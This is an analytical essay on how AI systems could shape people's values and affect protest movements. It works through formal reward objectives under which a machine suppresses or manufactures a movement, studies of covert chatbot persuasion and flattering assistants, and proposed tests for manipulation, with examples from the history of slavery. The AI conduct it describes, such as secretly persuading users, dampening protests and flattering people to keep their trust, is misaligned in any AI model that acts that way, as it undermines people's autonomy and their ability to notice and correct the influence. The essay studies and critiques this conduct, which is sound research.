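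## What would an AI do to a protest movement if it could influence people's values?

What an AI would do to a protest movement depends on whose values its designers told it to serve, and over how long a period. An AI rewarded for keeping people satisfied would suppress a movement if it predicted that converts would be harder to please than people are now. Other designs would leave the movement alone but never act on its demands. A few would let the movement succeed, but two of these require knowing how people's values would have developed without the AI, which may be impossible once people use it to organise.

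### When a machine's actions change values

In the dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues, the machine's actions can change both people's values, θ, and the state of the world. The machines in the last section followed values they could not affect.

The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could also stand for the combined preferences of a society. They define θ as everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges an outcome, including beliefs and moods, because the methods that learn rewards can't reliably separate these from preferences. A protest could therefore appear as a change in θ whether it corrects a false rumour or changes what people care about.

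In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. By his present values, seeing the theories is worth −100 and being left alone is worth 10. If he sees them, he becomes a believer, and by a believer's values seeing them is worth 100 and being left alone is worth −100. The best policy is never to show him the theories if judged by his present values, and always to show them if judged by a believer's. Carroll and colleagues call a model normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every set of values, θ, that could arise. Most moral change creates this ambiguity, since people before and after it disagree about what should happen.

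The paper defines influence by comparing a machine's policy with an inaction policy, under which the machine does nothing at every step. The path θ would take under that policy is the inaction baseline. A policy influences people's values if it makes any path of θ more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences people's values. Influence can be accidental or deliberate. It includes preventing a change that would otherwise have happened, so a machine can influence a society by keeping its values as they are.

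### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a machine. In the table, θ_t stands for people's values at step t, from θ_0 at the start to θ_H after the last of H steps. R(t; θ) is the value of what happens at step t, judged by the values θ, and Σ is the sum over all steps. When outcomes are uncertain, the machine uses expected values.

| Objective | What the machine maximises | In words |
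|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θ_t) | Judge each step by the values people hold at the time. |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_H) | Judge every step by the values people end up with. |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ_0) | Judge every step by the values people start with. |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × R(t; θ) | Judge each step by the values people would have held if the machine had done nothing. |
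| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θ_t), subject to P(path of θ) being the same as under inaction | Use real-time reward, but never influence people's values. |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θ_t), separately at each t | Judge only the present step, by present values. |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ′) | Judge every step by one set of values, θ′, that the designers chose. |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: V(π; θ) ≥ V(inaction; θ) for every θ | Choose a policy that no set of values judges worse than inaction. |

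In the last row, V(π; θ) is the expected total reward of policy π, measured by θ. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. If several policies pass the test, the machine must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better by one set of values and at least as good by all the others.

Some of these objectives resemble methods that companies already use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble real-time reward, because they learn from clicks, which reflect what users want at the time. RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have influenced them. It also resembles myopic reward, because training usually scores one reply at a time. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches are approximate.

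### A protest over five periods

An invented example, not taken from Carroll and colleagues, shows how differently a machine can treat a movement under the eight objectives. In each of five periods, the machine decides which of two laws applies and whether to dampen a protest, for instance by showing the marchers' posts to fewer people. Society starts with old values. If the machine leaves a protest alone, society holds new values from the next period on. Dampening the protest prevents this change for one period and subtracts 1 from the score under either set of values.

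| | By old values | By new values |
|---|---|---|
| Old law, per period | 10 | −10 |
| New law, per period | −10 | r |

The positive number r measures how satisfied people with new values are once they have the law they want. Inaction means keeping the old law and leaving the protest alone, so society then holds new values from the second period. The example is normatively ambiguous because the old law is best in all five periods judged by the old values, while the new law is best in all five judged by the new values.

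| Objective | What the machine does about the protest | Law | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, r below 9 | Dampens it in periods 1 to 4 | Old throughout | 46 |
| Real-time, r above 9 | Leaves it alone | New from period 2 | 10 + 4r |
| Final, r below 9 | Dampens it in all five periods | Old throughout | 45 |
| Final, r above 9 | Leaves it alone | New from period 1 | 5r |
| Initial | Leaves it alone | Old throughout | 50 |
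| Natural-shifts, constrained or myopic | Leaves it alone | New from period 2 | 10 + 4r |
| Privileged, designers chose old values | Leaves it alone | Old throughout | 50 |
| Privileged, designers chose new values | Leaves it alone | New from period 1 | 5r |
| ParetoUD | Leaves it alone | Old throughout | 50 by old values, −50 by new |

**Real-time reward.** Each time the machine dampens the protest, it receives 10 − 1 = 9 for that period and keeps society's old values for the next. In the fifth period it leaves the protest alone, because no later period follows, and receives the full 10. Its total is 4 × 9 + 10 = 46. If it leaves the first protest alone, it receives 10 in the first period and r in each of the other four. With r = 5, that totals only 30, so the machine suppresses the movement.

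The number r does not measure whether the new values are better. People who have come to care about an injustice may be less content than before, even after a reform, because they now notice the injustices that remain. A real-time machine would count their greater concern as a loss.

The comparison also assumes that a point is worth the same under both sets of values. Suppose r is 5, and someone doubles all the numbers in the new-values column. People with new values would still prefer the new law to the old one, but r would now be 10, and the machine would leave the protest alone and score 50. Carroll and colleagues give a more worrying case. Under a person's natural values, inaction is worth 5 and influence is worth 0. Under her influenced values, inaction is worth 25 and influence is worth 20. She prefers inaction either way, but a real-time machine influences her at every step except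 the last, because it then scores 20 per step instead of 5.

The **final reward** scores all five periods by the values people end up with, including periods before anyone held those values. To keep the old values to the end, the machine must dampen the fifth protest too, for a total of 45. If r is above 9, it scores higher by letting the protest succeed and enacting the new law at once. Society then spends the first period under a law it opposes, which the machine counts as a benefit because people will later approve of the law.

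A machine that maximizes **initial reward** judges everything by the old values. It will keep the old law whether or not people protest, so dampening the protest would lower the total by 1 and gain nothing. It therefore lets the protest continue and never changes the law. Society lives for four periods under a law it has come to reject, and by the values people hold at the time, the total is 10 − 40 = −30. Carroll and colleagues describe a related danger, reward lock-in, in which a machine keeps one person's reward function from changing as it otherwise would. They adapted the term from value lock-in, which usually refers to whole societies. In this example, maximizing initial reward locks in the law while people's values change, whereas maximizing real-time or final reward can lock in the values themselves.

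The machine's tolerance also depends on the movement having no power. If people with new values could pass the new law themselves, an initial-reward machine would suppress the movement, because by the old values dampening the protest in the first four periods would score 46 and leaving it alone would score −30.

Under **privileged reward**, the machine acts on the values its designers chose. It has no reason to dampen the protest, because neither law depends on what society currently wants.

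**ParetoUD.** Inaction scores 50 by the old values, the maximum. Each period under the new law lowers that total by 20, and each period of dampening lowers it by 1. Only inaction passes the test, so the machine never changes the law. In effect, the old values block the new law even after nobody holds them. If the new law had been in place from the start and inaction had meant keeping it, the new values would have blocked the old law instead.

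ParetoUD can permit a change when the present situation is bad by all the values involved. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Her present self and both possible future selves think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. Protest movements rarely have this advantage, because meeting their demands would be a loss by some people's present values.

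### Why long-term planning encourages influence

The machine in the five-period example influences society by preventing a change, while the first theorem in Carroll and colleagues' paper concerns a machine that causes one. The theorem applies to finite models with no randomness and two possible sets of values. In these models, people move from the first set to the second only if the machine makes them, and they can never go back.

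Suppose that once people's values have changed, some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward than any policy that avoids changing them. By Theorem 1, if the machine plans far enough ahead, every policy that is best by real-time reward will change people's values.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a recurring gain. Reaching the change takes a limited number of steps, so the reward lost along the way is also limited. Because the model is finite and has no randomness, any fixed policy eventually repeats the same cycle of rewards, and its long-run average doesn't depend on the early steps. If the average gain from influence is more than some positive number ε per step, the total gain exceeds εh over a long enough horizon of h steps. Since εh grows without limit as h increases, the gain eventually exceeds the loss.

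Bob's case fits the theorem's pattern, although he can go back to his old values. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but over three steps it is 100, compared with 30. So a machine that plans three steps ahead will make him believe the theories.

The same reasoning can lead a machine to start a movement. Suppose that in the five-period example nobody protests unless the machine organises it, that doing so reduces the score once by 8, and that r is 11. Over five periods, starting a movement scores 2 + 4 × 11 = 46, which is less than the 50 for keeping the old law and the old values. Over ten periods, starting a movement scores 2 + 9 × 11 = 101, which is more than the 100 for keeping them. A real-time machine may therefore suppress a genuine movement in one society and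 manufacture one in another, depending on how easy the converts would be to please.

Shortening an AI's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommender that considers only the next click may choose misleading headlines, whereas one that looks further ahead can learn that they reduce the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

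It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Some recommenders choose one video at a time but score each by the predicted length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on its own results, and its predictions become accurate enough, it will approach the policy that is best over the whole session. In the five-period example, a machine that chose one action at a time but scored each by predicted satisfaction over all remaining periods would dampen the protest just as a real-time machine does.

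### Why three objectives let the movement succeed

A natural-shifts machine judges the first period by the old values and the rest by the new ones, whatever it does to the protest, so it gains nothing by keeping people's values as they are. A constrained machine is not allowed to dampen the protest, because doing so would change the path of θ. A myopic machine takes into account the cost of dampening but not the later benefit. All three therefore leave the protest alone and change the law once society holds new values.

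None of the three assesses what the protest is for, so all three would also let a movement succeed if it led people who had condemned slavery to accept it.

The result also depends on the protest itself doing no harm. Suppose each protest that the machine leaves alone blocks roads, which counts as a loss of 2 in that period. Dampening it counts as a loss of only 1, so a myopic machine now dampens it in all five periods and the movement fails. A natural-shifts machine compares one disruptive protest with five periods of dampening, so it still leaves the first protest alone.

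If the disruption causes a loss of 6, a natural-shifts machine also dampens every protest, because doing so causes a total loss of only 5. It still enacts the new law in the second period, because people would have wanted it by then if the machine had done nothing. Society ends up with the law the protesters demanded, but the population opposes it. Only the constrained machine still leaves the protest alone. Many movements disrupt daily life on purpose, so dampening disruptive protests is a serious weakness of the other two machines.

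In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constraint allows the machine only inaction. It also prevents the machine from helping people develop better values than they would have developed without it. In Britain in 1789, for example, a constrained machine could not have shown people the plan of the slave ship Brookes if that would have turned them against the slave trade sooner.

### When a machine cannot do nothing

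Natural-shifts and constrained reward both require the designers to say what inaction is. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine has an action that counts as doing nothing, and acknowledge that it can be hard to identify in practice. If a machine only operates a swimming pool's gate, inaction might mean leaving the gate as it is. But if it also runs the feeds, search engines and messaging services through which people hear about a sit-in, it has to rank the organisers' posts somehow, and it is harder to say which ranking would count as inaction.

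Researchers who measure how much social media algorithms amplify certain posts have the same problem. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers have compared the algorithm with a feed that shows the newest posts first, with random recommendations, with other recommenders and with having no platform at all. They still disagree about which comparison is appropriate.

How designers define inaction for an AI that must not influence people's values can decide whether a protest movement succeeds. Suppose a protest will change a society's values if at least 25 per cent of people hear about it. A newest-first feed would show it to 30 per cent of people, and a random feed would show it to 5 per cent. The AI must let the movement succeed if inaction means the newest-first feed and let it fail if inaction means the random feed, and it obeys the rule against influence either way.

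Switching the platform off would not provide a neutral comparison either. People who have organised through it for years may have lost the mailing lists, meeting places and habits they would have used otherwise, so they would behave differently after a shutdown than if nobody had built the platform.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that past data cannot show how people will respond to a powerful AI system. They call the effects of running such a system at scale, among people who know about it and adapt to it, "unobservable by construction". They argue that even a very capable machine could not work out these effects by prediction, because the situation is new, the number of possible interactions is enormous, and people respond to predictions about themselves. Organisers who learned that the machine predicted their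 movement would fail might give up or work harder, and either response could change the outcome.

These are strong reasons to doubt a precise baseline, but some estimates are still useful. If a machine hides all posts about a march, it has clearly influenced people, whichever ordinary feed is used as the baseline. The baseline helps least in closer cases, where several reasonable feeds would lead to different results.

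Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem. The proposal in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the objection that we can't tell from expressed preferences alone whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want. In the five-period example, people are content with the old law after the machine has dampened their protests. A survey would find the same contentment in a society where nobody had ever wanted to protest.

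### Could AI systems already be freezing opinions?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that value lock-in could result from a feedback loop, even if no AI plans to suppress anyone. Language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from people again. Some ideas become dominant and persist, while the alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes her own imperfect measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. She treats its answer as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier opinion. The AI then learns from her updated belief, so the group counts the same evidence repeatedly.

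Let N be the number of people plus one for the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's belief. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and has zero probability of reaching it if the product is more than 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.2, the product is 4, and the group becomes confident in a false answer.

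People in this version of the model never talk to one another. Letting them talk would not help, because they would then double-count each other's opinions as well. But real people can check where a claim came from or give less weight to opinions they have already heard, and a movement can introduce an argument that nobody had counted before. The model also concerns questions with a correct answer, so it applies to moral values only by analogy.

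Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had access to all their opinions. The group converged near one extreme on each of four topics from an online debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and language models may be easier to sway than humans.

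The researchers looked for signs of the same process in 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics and religion were in the users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three updates to the underlying models. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among conversations with GPT-4 and rose among those with GPT-3.5-turbo. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

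Qiu and colleagues do not know what caused the drops and call their evidence preliminary. People may have started using the chatbot for different tasks. Even if the range of topics people raise with a chatbot really did narrow, that would not show that their values had become more alike.

### Assistants that remember too well

An AI personal assistant might slow moral change just by being faithful to what its user used to value. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models this possibility. In the model, each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, which moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values at every step. The user's values move towards the assistant's estimate with strength α, and towards the values that best suit current conditions with strength w.

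If those conditions change steadily by an amount v per step, the user ends up behind them by

v(α + λ)/(λw).

In Tomašev and colleagues' standard settings, λ is 0.1 and w is 0.05. If the assistant has no influence (α = 0), the user lags by 20 steps' worth of change. The lag doubles to 40 steps when α is 0.1 and reaches 120 when α is 0.5. An assistant that learns faster does less harm, and when α is 0.1, raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24.

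They also simulated a sudden, very large change in conditions. A population with weak assistant influence recovered quickly, but one with strong influence stayed far from the values that suited the new conditions. People kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and show that flattery makes it harder to escape by hiding any disagreement.

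These simulations explore what would happen if assistants influenced people, with the strength of that influence assumed rather than measured. The model also fits protest movements poorly because the best values are set from outside, as those that benefit people most under current conditions, and adapting to them always counts as an improvement. By that standard, a Briton who refused to profit from slavery in 1780 might have been badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues do not draw that moral conclusion, and they acknowledge that resisting a social process can be morally necessary.

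### How much can a chatbot change people's minds?

Experiments provide better evidence of how strongly AI can influence people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a language model that researchers had told to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o changed people's views 41 per cent more than a written message from the same model did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 changed them 52 per cent more. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

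Participants in such studies have agreed to discuss politics, which most people rarely do with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use. The study was partly a response to an incident in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball.

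The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

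Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point of support and the conversation effect to about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The hidden arguments had little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to make them. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversations with only a third of the people the chatbot was meant to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but by the end 40 per cent had still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

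Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for issues people seldom think about, but a protest movement makes people think about its issue. Gethin and Pons found that many of them turn to search engines, and many would now put the same questions to a chatbot. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to describe it favourably. Participants' attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion was therefore several times more effective when the subject was sure to come up.

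Even a shift of one percentage point could matter to a movement, because the protest waves that Gethin and Pons studied moved policy opinions by an average of only 0.8 points.

The machine in the five-period example might not need to persuade anyone, because it could weaken a protest by controlling who hears about it. Velez and colleagues did not test this, since their chatbot left the rest of what participants read and watched unchanged. In Kuran's example, an uprising begins once people think the opposition has 20 per cent support. A feed that kept their estimates below that figure could prevent the uprising without changing anyone's private preferences.

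## Can a formal test tell moral progress from manipulation?

A formal test can detect some forms of manipulation, but no test can recognise moral progress just by comparing what people want before and after a change, because a change for the better can look the same in that comparison as a change for the worse. Tests that also examine how the change happened do better, though most of them either approve some terrible changes or require designers to make a moral judgement first.

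### Two cases with the same mathematics

An appendix by Carroll and colleagues gives Bob, whom an assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist, a counterpart named Diana. She is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic and then values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The energetic Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she will resent it then.

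These numbers are the same as Bob's. Diana becomes tired again if the trainer stops, just as Bob returns to his old views if the assistant stops showing him conspiracy theories. Yet many people would want an AI to nudge Diana but not Bob.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has one right answer, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it. An objective is a rule that determines the best policy from a model's states, actions and rewards. It gives the same policy for two models that differ only in their labels, as Diana's and Bob's do, so any objective that makes it best to nudge Diana also makes it best to show Bob the conspiracy theories.

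The comparison of eight objectives supports this. Over more than two steps, real-time and final reward influence both people. Initial, natural-shifts, constrained and myopic reward and ParetoUD influence neither. Privileged reward can treat the two differently, but only if the designers choose the energetic Diana's values and the original Bob's, which means answering the moral question themselves.

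One could object that the trainer should leave Diana alone too. She may have good reasons to rest, and Carroll and colleagues rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. If they are right, a cautious objective handles both cases well. The argument would be stronger with a pair of cases where inaction is clearly a mistake in one and clearly right in the other.

Another objection is that the models leave out too much. A fuller model would include the facts that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions. They reply that designers of a general-purpose system cannot list everything that matters morally, and that a machine could easily learn the same rewards for cases that people judge differently.

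### How white Southerners came to praise slavery

The history of slavery provides a stronger pair. As the movement against slavery grew in the 1830s, white leaders in the American South began to defend slavery more confidently. In February 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good" in a speech reprinted in Teaching American History's *Slavery a Positive Good*.

In his *Cornerstone Address* of March 1861, Alexander Stephens described the change as a moral discovery. Stephens was vice-president of the Confederacy, which the seceding slave states had just formed. He said that Thomas Jefferson and most leading statesmen of Jefferson's time had been mistaken in thinking slavery wrong in principle, and that many people in his audience could remember when white Southerners still made the same mistake. He compared the slow acceptance of racial inequality to the slow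 acceptance of Galileo's astronomy.

In *Proslavery Writing*, the historian John Patrick Daly reports that historians agree Southern arguments for slavery after 1831 differed significantly from earlier ones, and that many more people made them. But historians no longer accept the common textbook claim that the South called slavery a "necessary evil" before 1831 and a "positive good" afterwards. Most Southern writers defended slavery only as their own region practised it, and did not claim that it would last for ever. UGA Press, describing a book by Larry Tise, puts the contrast between the two periods more strongly, stating that most slaveowners in the 1830s would still have called slavery an evil and wanted it ended quickly. There was clearly a change, though Stephens had a motive to exaggerate it because he was justifying a new government.

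Like abolition, the defence of slavery was an organised effort. In 1831 William Lloyd Garrison founded an abolitionist newspaper, the *Liberator*, and Nat Turner led a revolt of enslaved people in Virginia. Southern ministers, professors and novelists responded with many written defences of slavery. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister, wrote the best-selling proslavery tract of the period, a catalogue of biblical passages that seemed to approve of slavery. The Presbyterians, Methodists and Baptists each split into northern and southern churches. The cotton boom gave white Southerners a financial reason to welcome these arguments, and many believed God was rewarding them with prosperity.

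Some of the apparent agreement was probably preference falsification, because Southerners drove out people who publicly questioned the morality of slaveholding. But much of it seems to have been sincere. Daly writes in *When Slavery Was Called Freedom* (2002) that white Southerners became, if anything, more convinced of their cause after losing the Civil War, when defending slavery could no longer protect their property.

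Suppose one AI could distribute abolitionist pamphlets in Britain in 1787, and another could distribute proslavery sermons in South Carolina in 1831. If the readers in both places have Bob's numbers, they dislike the material at first and want more of it once it has persuaded them. The formal model is the same in both cases, but treating them alike is much harder to defend than leaving both Bob and Diana alone.

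Adding the preferences of enslaved people would distinguish the cases, because enslaved people stood to gain from one campaign and lose from the other. But the designers would first have to decide that those preferences count.

### Who controls the change?

In *The Value Change Problem*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are better.

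Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for several weeks until he learns to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed. Daniel directs the process and can stop at any time, while the cult takes that control away from Elsa. Finley falls in between, since the system makes stopping harder but not impossible. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point for judging whether a change in values is legitimate, not a complete account.

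By this standard, most of the change in British opinion was legitimate. People could put down a pamphlet, refuse to sign a petition or go back to buying sugar. But many of them were more like Finley than Daniel, because they came across the plan of the slave ship *Brookes* without looking for it.

Slaveholders are a harder case. If Anderson is right that powerful people learn only when others disrupt their routines, the protests most likely to change a slaveholder's mind are ones he would never have chosen to face. Under Ammann's test, that might count against those protests. A defender could answer that a revolt or an escape limits what a slaveholder can do but leaves him free to decide what to believe.

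The proslavery movement does worse on this test, because its supporters restricted what white Southerners could hear. According to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*, abolitionists mailed large amounts of literature to the South in 1835, and postmasters refused to deliver it, with President Andrew Jackson's approval. From 1836 to 1844, a "gag rule" kept antislavery petitions out of the House of Representatives. Some politicians wanted to send the petitions to a committee and argue against them there. Calhoun opposed even that, warning that the clearest right "may be rendered doubtful, if once admitted to be a subject of controversy".

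A white child who grew up in South Carolina in the 1840s therefore had little chance to hear arguments against slavery, and would have taken a serious risk by making them. Ammann's test can detect this problem without assuming that slavery is wrong.

But the test would not have ruled out every proslavery conversion. Calhoun and other leaders seem to have controlled their own opinions. After Turner's revolt, Virginia's legislature openly debated ending slavery and rejected the idea. If the South had kept allowing open debate and still come to call slavery a positive good, the change would have passed the test.

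The test also applies only to people whose values change. A planter might come to admire slavery entirely by his own choice while denying self-determination to everyone he enslaved. Slavery harmed them whether or not their values changed, so the test does not capture that harm.

Calhoun similarly accused his opponents, saying that abolitionism had "taken possession of the pulpit, of the schools" and much of the press in the North, and was teaching the next generation to hate the South. Both movements tried to reach the young. A machine could have found out whose letters the post office refused to deliver, but it could not have settled the dispute by counting schools and sermons.

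### Preventing a change can also be a wrong

Ammann argues that an AI that never influenced anyone would not avoid these problems, because preventing people from developing new values restricts their freedom to shape their own lives. Anyone who wants that freedom for themselves should want it for others too. Ammann also uses John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about morality.

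A machine could obstruct such changes by accident. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which people who turn a value into a score start to notice what the score measures and overlook the rest. For example, an employer who reads job applications may discover a quality she had not thought to look for. Software that ranks the applications by her existing criteria will ignore that quality, and she will lose the chance to learn that she cares about it. A system that described every job by pay, hours and commuting distance would likewise have left out Carmita Wood's complaint.

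Mill's argument supports open debate, but it doesn't favour either side. In 1831 a white Southerner could have cited his society's past mistakes as a reason to reconsider its dislike of slavery.

Judging only the process can also rule out very good changes. Ammann accepts that the test would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but thinks it is worth missing some good changes to avoid much worse ones.

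### Does the change leave people at peace with themselves?

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose limits on a machine's influence over a person, which the machine could in principle calculate. The machine tries to increase her well-being, but it may choose only policies that stay within those limits. Kanwal and Tran treat her preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values.

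One limit concerns inner coherence:

Σ γ^t D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε.

Here θ_t is the person's preferences at step t, s_t is her situation (including her beliefs), and D measures how much the layers disagree. The factor γ, at most 1, can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designers allow.

Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure D, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Measured in bits, this divergence is 0 when two layers recommend each action with the same probability and 1 when they never recommend the same action.

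Suppose that in 1791 a London shopper's wants and values both give a 90 per cent probability of buying sugar, so D is 0. Then she sees the plan of the *Brookes*. Her wants stay the same, but the probability under her values falls to 10 per cent, and D rises to 0.53. She struggles with temptation for four weeks before she loses her taste for sugar. With γ = 1, her total over the four weeks is about 2.1.

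Suppose a Virginia planter thinks slavery is an evil but wants to keep the people he has enslaved. The probability of keeping them is 90 per cent under his wants and 10 per cent under his values, so his D is also 0.53. After ten weeks, his total is 5.3. But if a sermon convinces him after the first week that slavery is good, his values come to match his wants and his total stays at 0.53.

| | Total conflict over ten weeks |
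|---|---|
| Shopper who never sees the plan | 0 |
| Shopper who sees it and gives up sugar after four weeks | 2.1 |
| Planter who goes on thinking slavery is an evil | 5.3 |
| Planter whom a sermon persuades after one week | 0.53 |

If ε is 1, the limit allows an AI to give the planter the sermon, but not to leave him troubled or to show the shopper the plan. This measure favors an ideology that soothes people's consciences over a movement that makes them uneasy about what they are doing.

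Kanwal and Tran did not intend this. In their example, someone works so hard to support his family that the work starts to damage family life, and they suggest changing the work goal to serve his deeper commitment to them. By the same reasoning, the planter should free the people he enslaves. But the formula gives the same score whichever layer changes. Designers could add a rule that values take priority over wants, but a sermon could still change the values themselves.

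Abolition does not always do badly on this test. Many Britons felt uneasy about slavery before the campaign began, and joining it may have resolved an inner conflict they had lived with for years.

### Does the person approve afterwards?

Another of their limits is reflective endorsement, which tests whether a person, judging by the values she holds at the end, would wish events had gone differently. An AI's policy is acceptable only if her dissatisfaction stays below a set level.

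This test can catch some harmful influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They found that some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, and some of these users said things such as "it wasn't me".

The test cannot detect indoctrination that works completely, because the person ends up approving of it. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he approves of having seen them, and Elsa may be grateful to the cult. White Southerners who were surer of their cause after the war than before it would have endorsed the proslavery sermons of their youth. British abolition also passes the test, but so would almost any change that people come to accept.

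The verdict can also depend on when the assessment takes place. Someone who signed a petition against the slave trade in 1792 might have regretted it a few years later, after the revolt in Saint-Domingue had frightened the public, but felt proud of it in 1807. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their version has this problem, and mention judging over a longer period as an alternative.

People may not notice that someone has influenced them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change the rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Participants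 discussed four other cases with a neutral chatbot.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion, although equal ratings are only indirect evidence. The design is also weak because the chatbot always pushed moral ratings towards the middle of the scale, and people's ordinary inconsistency in moral judgements would move extreme ratings in the same direction. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out, but the study is small and needs repeating.

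If the result holds up, asking people whether they approve of an influence will miss much of it. Their approval can even mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

### Was the influence small enough?

Kanwal and Tran also limit how far an AI may move people's preferences from a baseline. If Δ_t is the distance at step t between the average preferences expected with the AI and those expected under the baseline, the limits are

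Σ Δ_t ≤ B and Δ_t ≤ δ at every step.

B is a total budget for influence, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose that support for abolition would stay at 20 per cent under the baseline, and that an AI raises it by five points a year. The gaps over four years are 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, which add up to 50. An AI that lowered support by five points a year would also score 50, because the total ignores the direction of the change, so any budget that stops one of these AIs also stops the other.

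A small change can also exceed the budget if it lasts. If the AI raises support by five points once and the gap never closes, the total grows by five every year and exceeds a budget of 40 in the ninth. Yet the formula can fail to detect a large influence because it compares averages. An AI that was equally likely to move a person 40 points towards abolition or 40 points away from it would have an expected effect of zero.

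The test's result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran allow it to vary, so an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already involve serious harm, such as discrimination or violence, and say that an AI may need to intervene in those cases. That would allow an AI to argue against slavery in South Carolina, but only if its designers had already classed slavery as a serious harm.

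### Did people come to believe more falsehoods?

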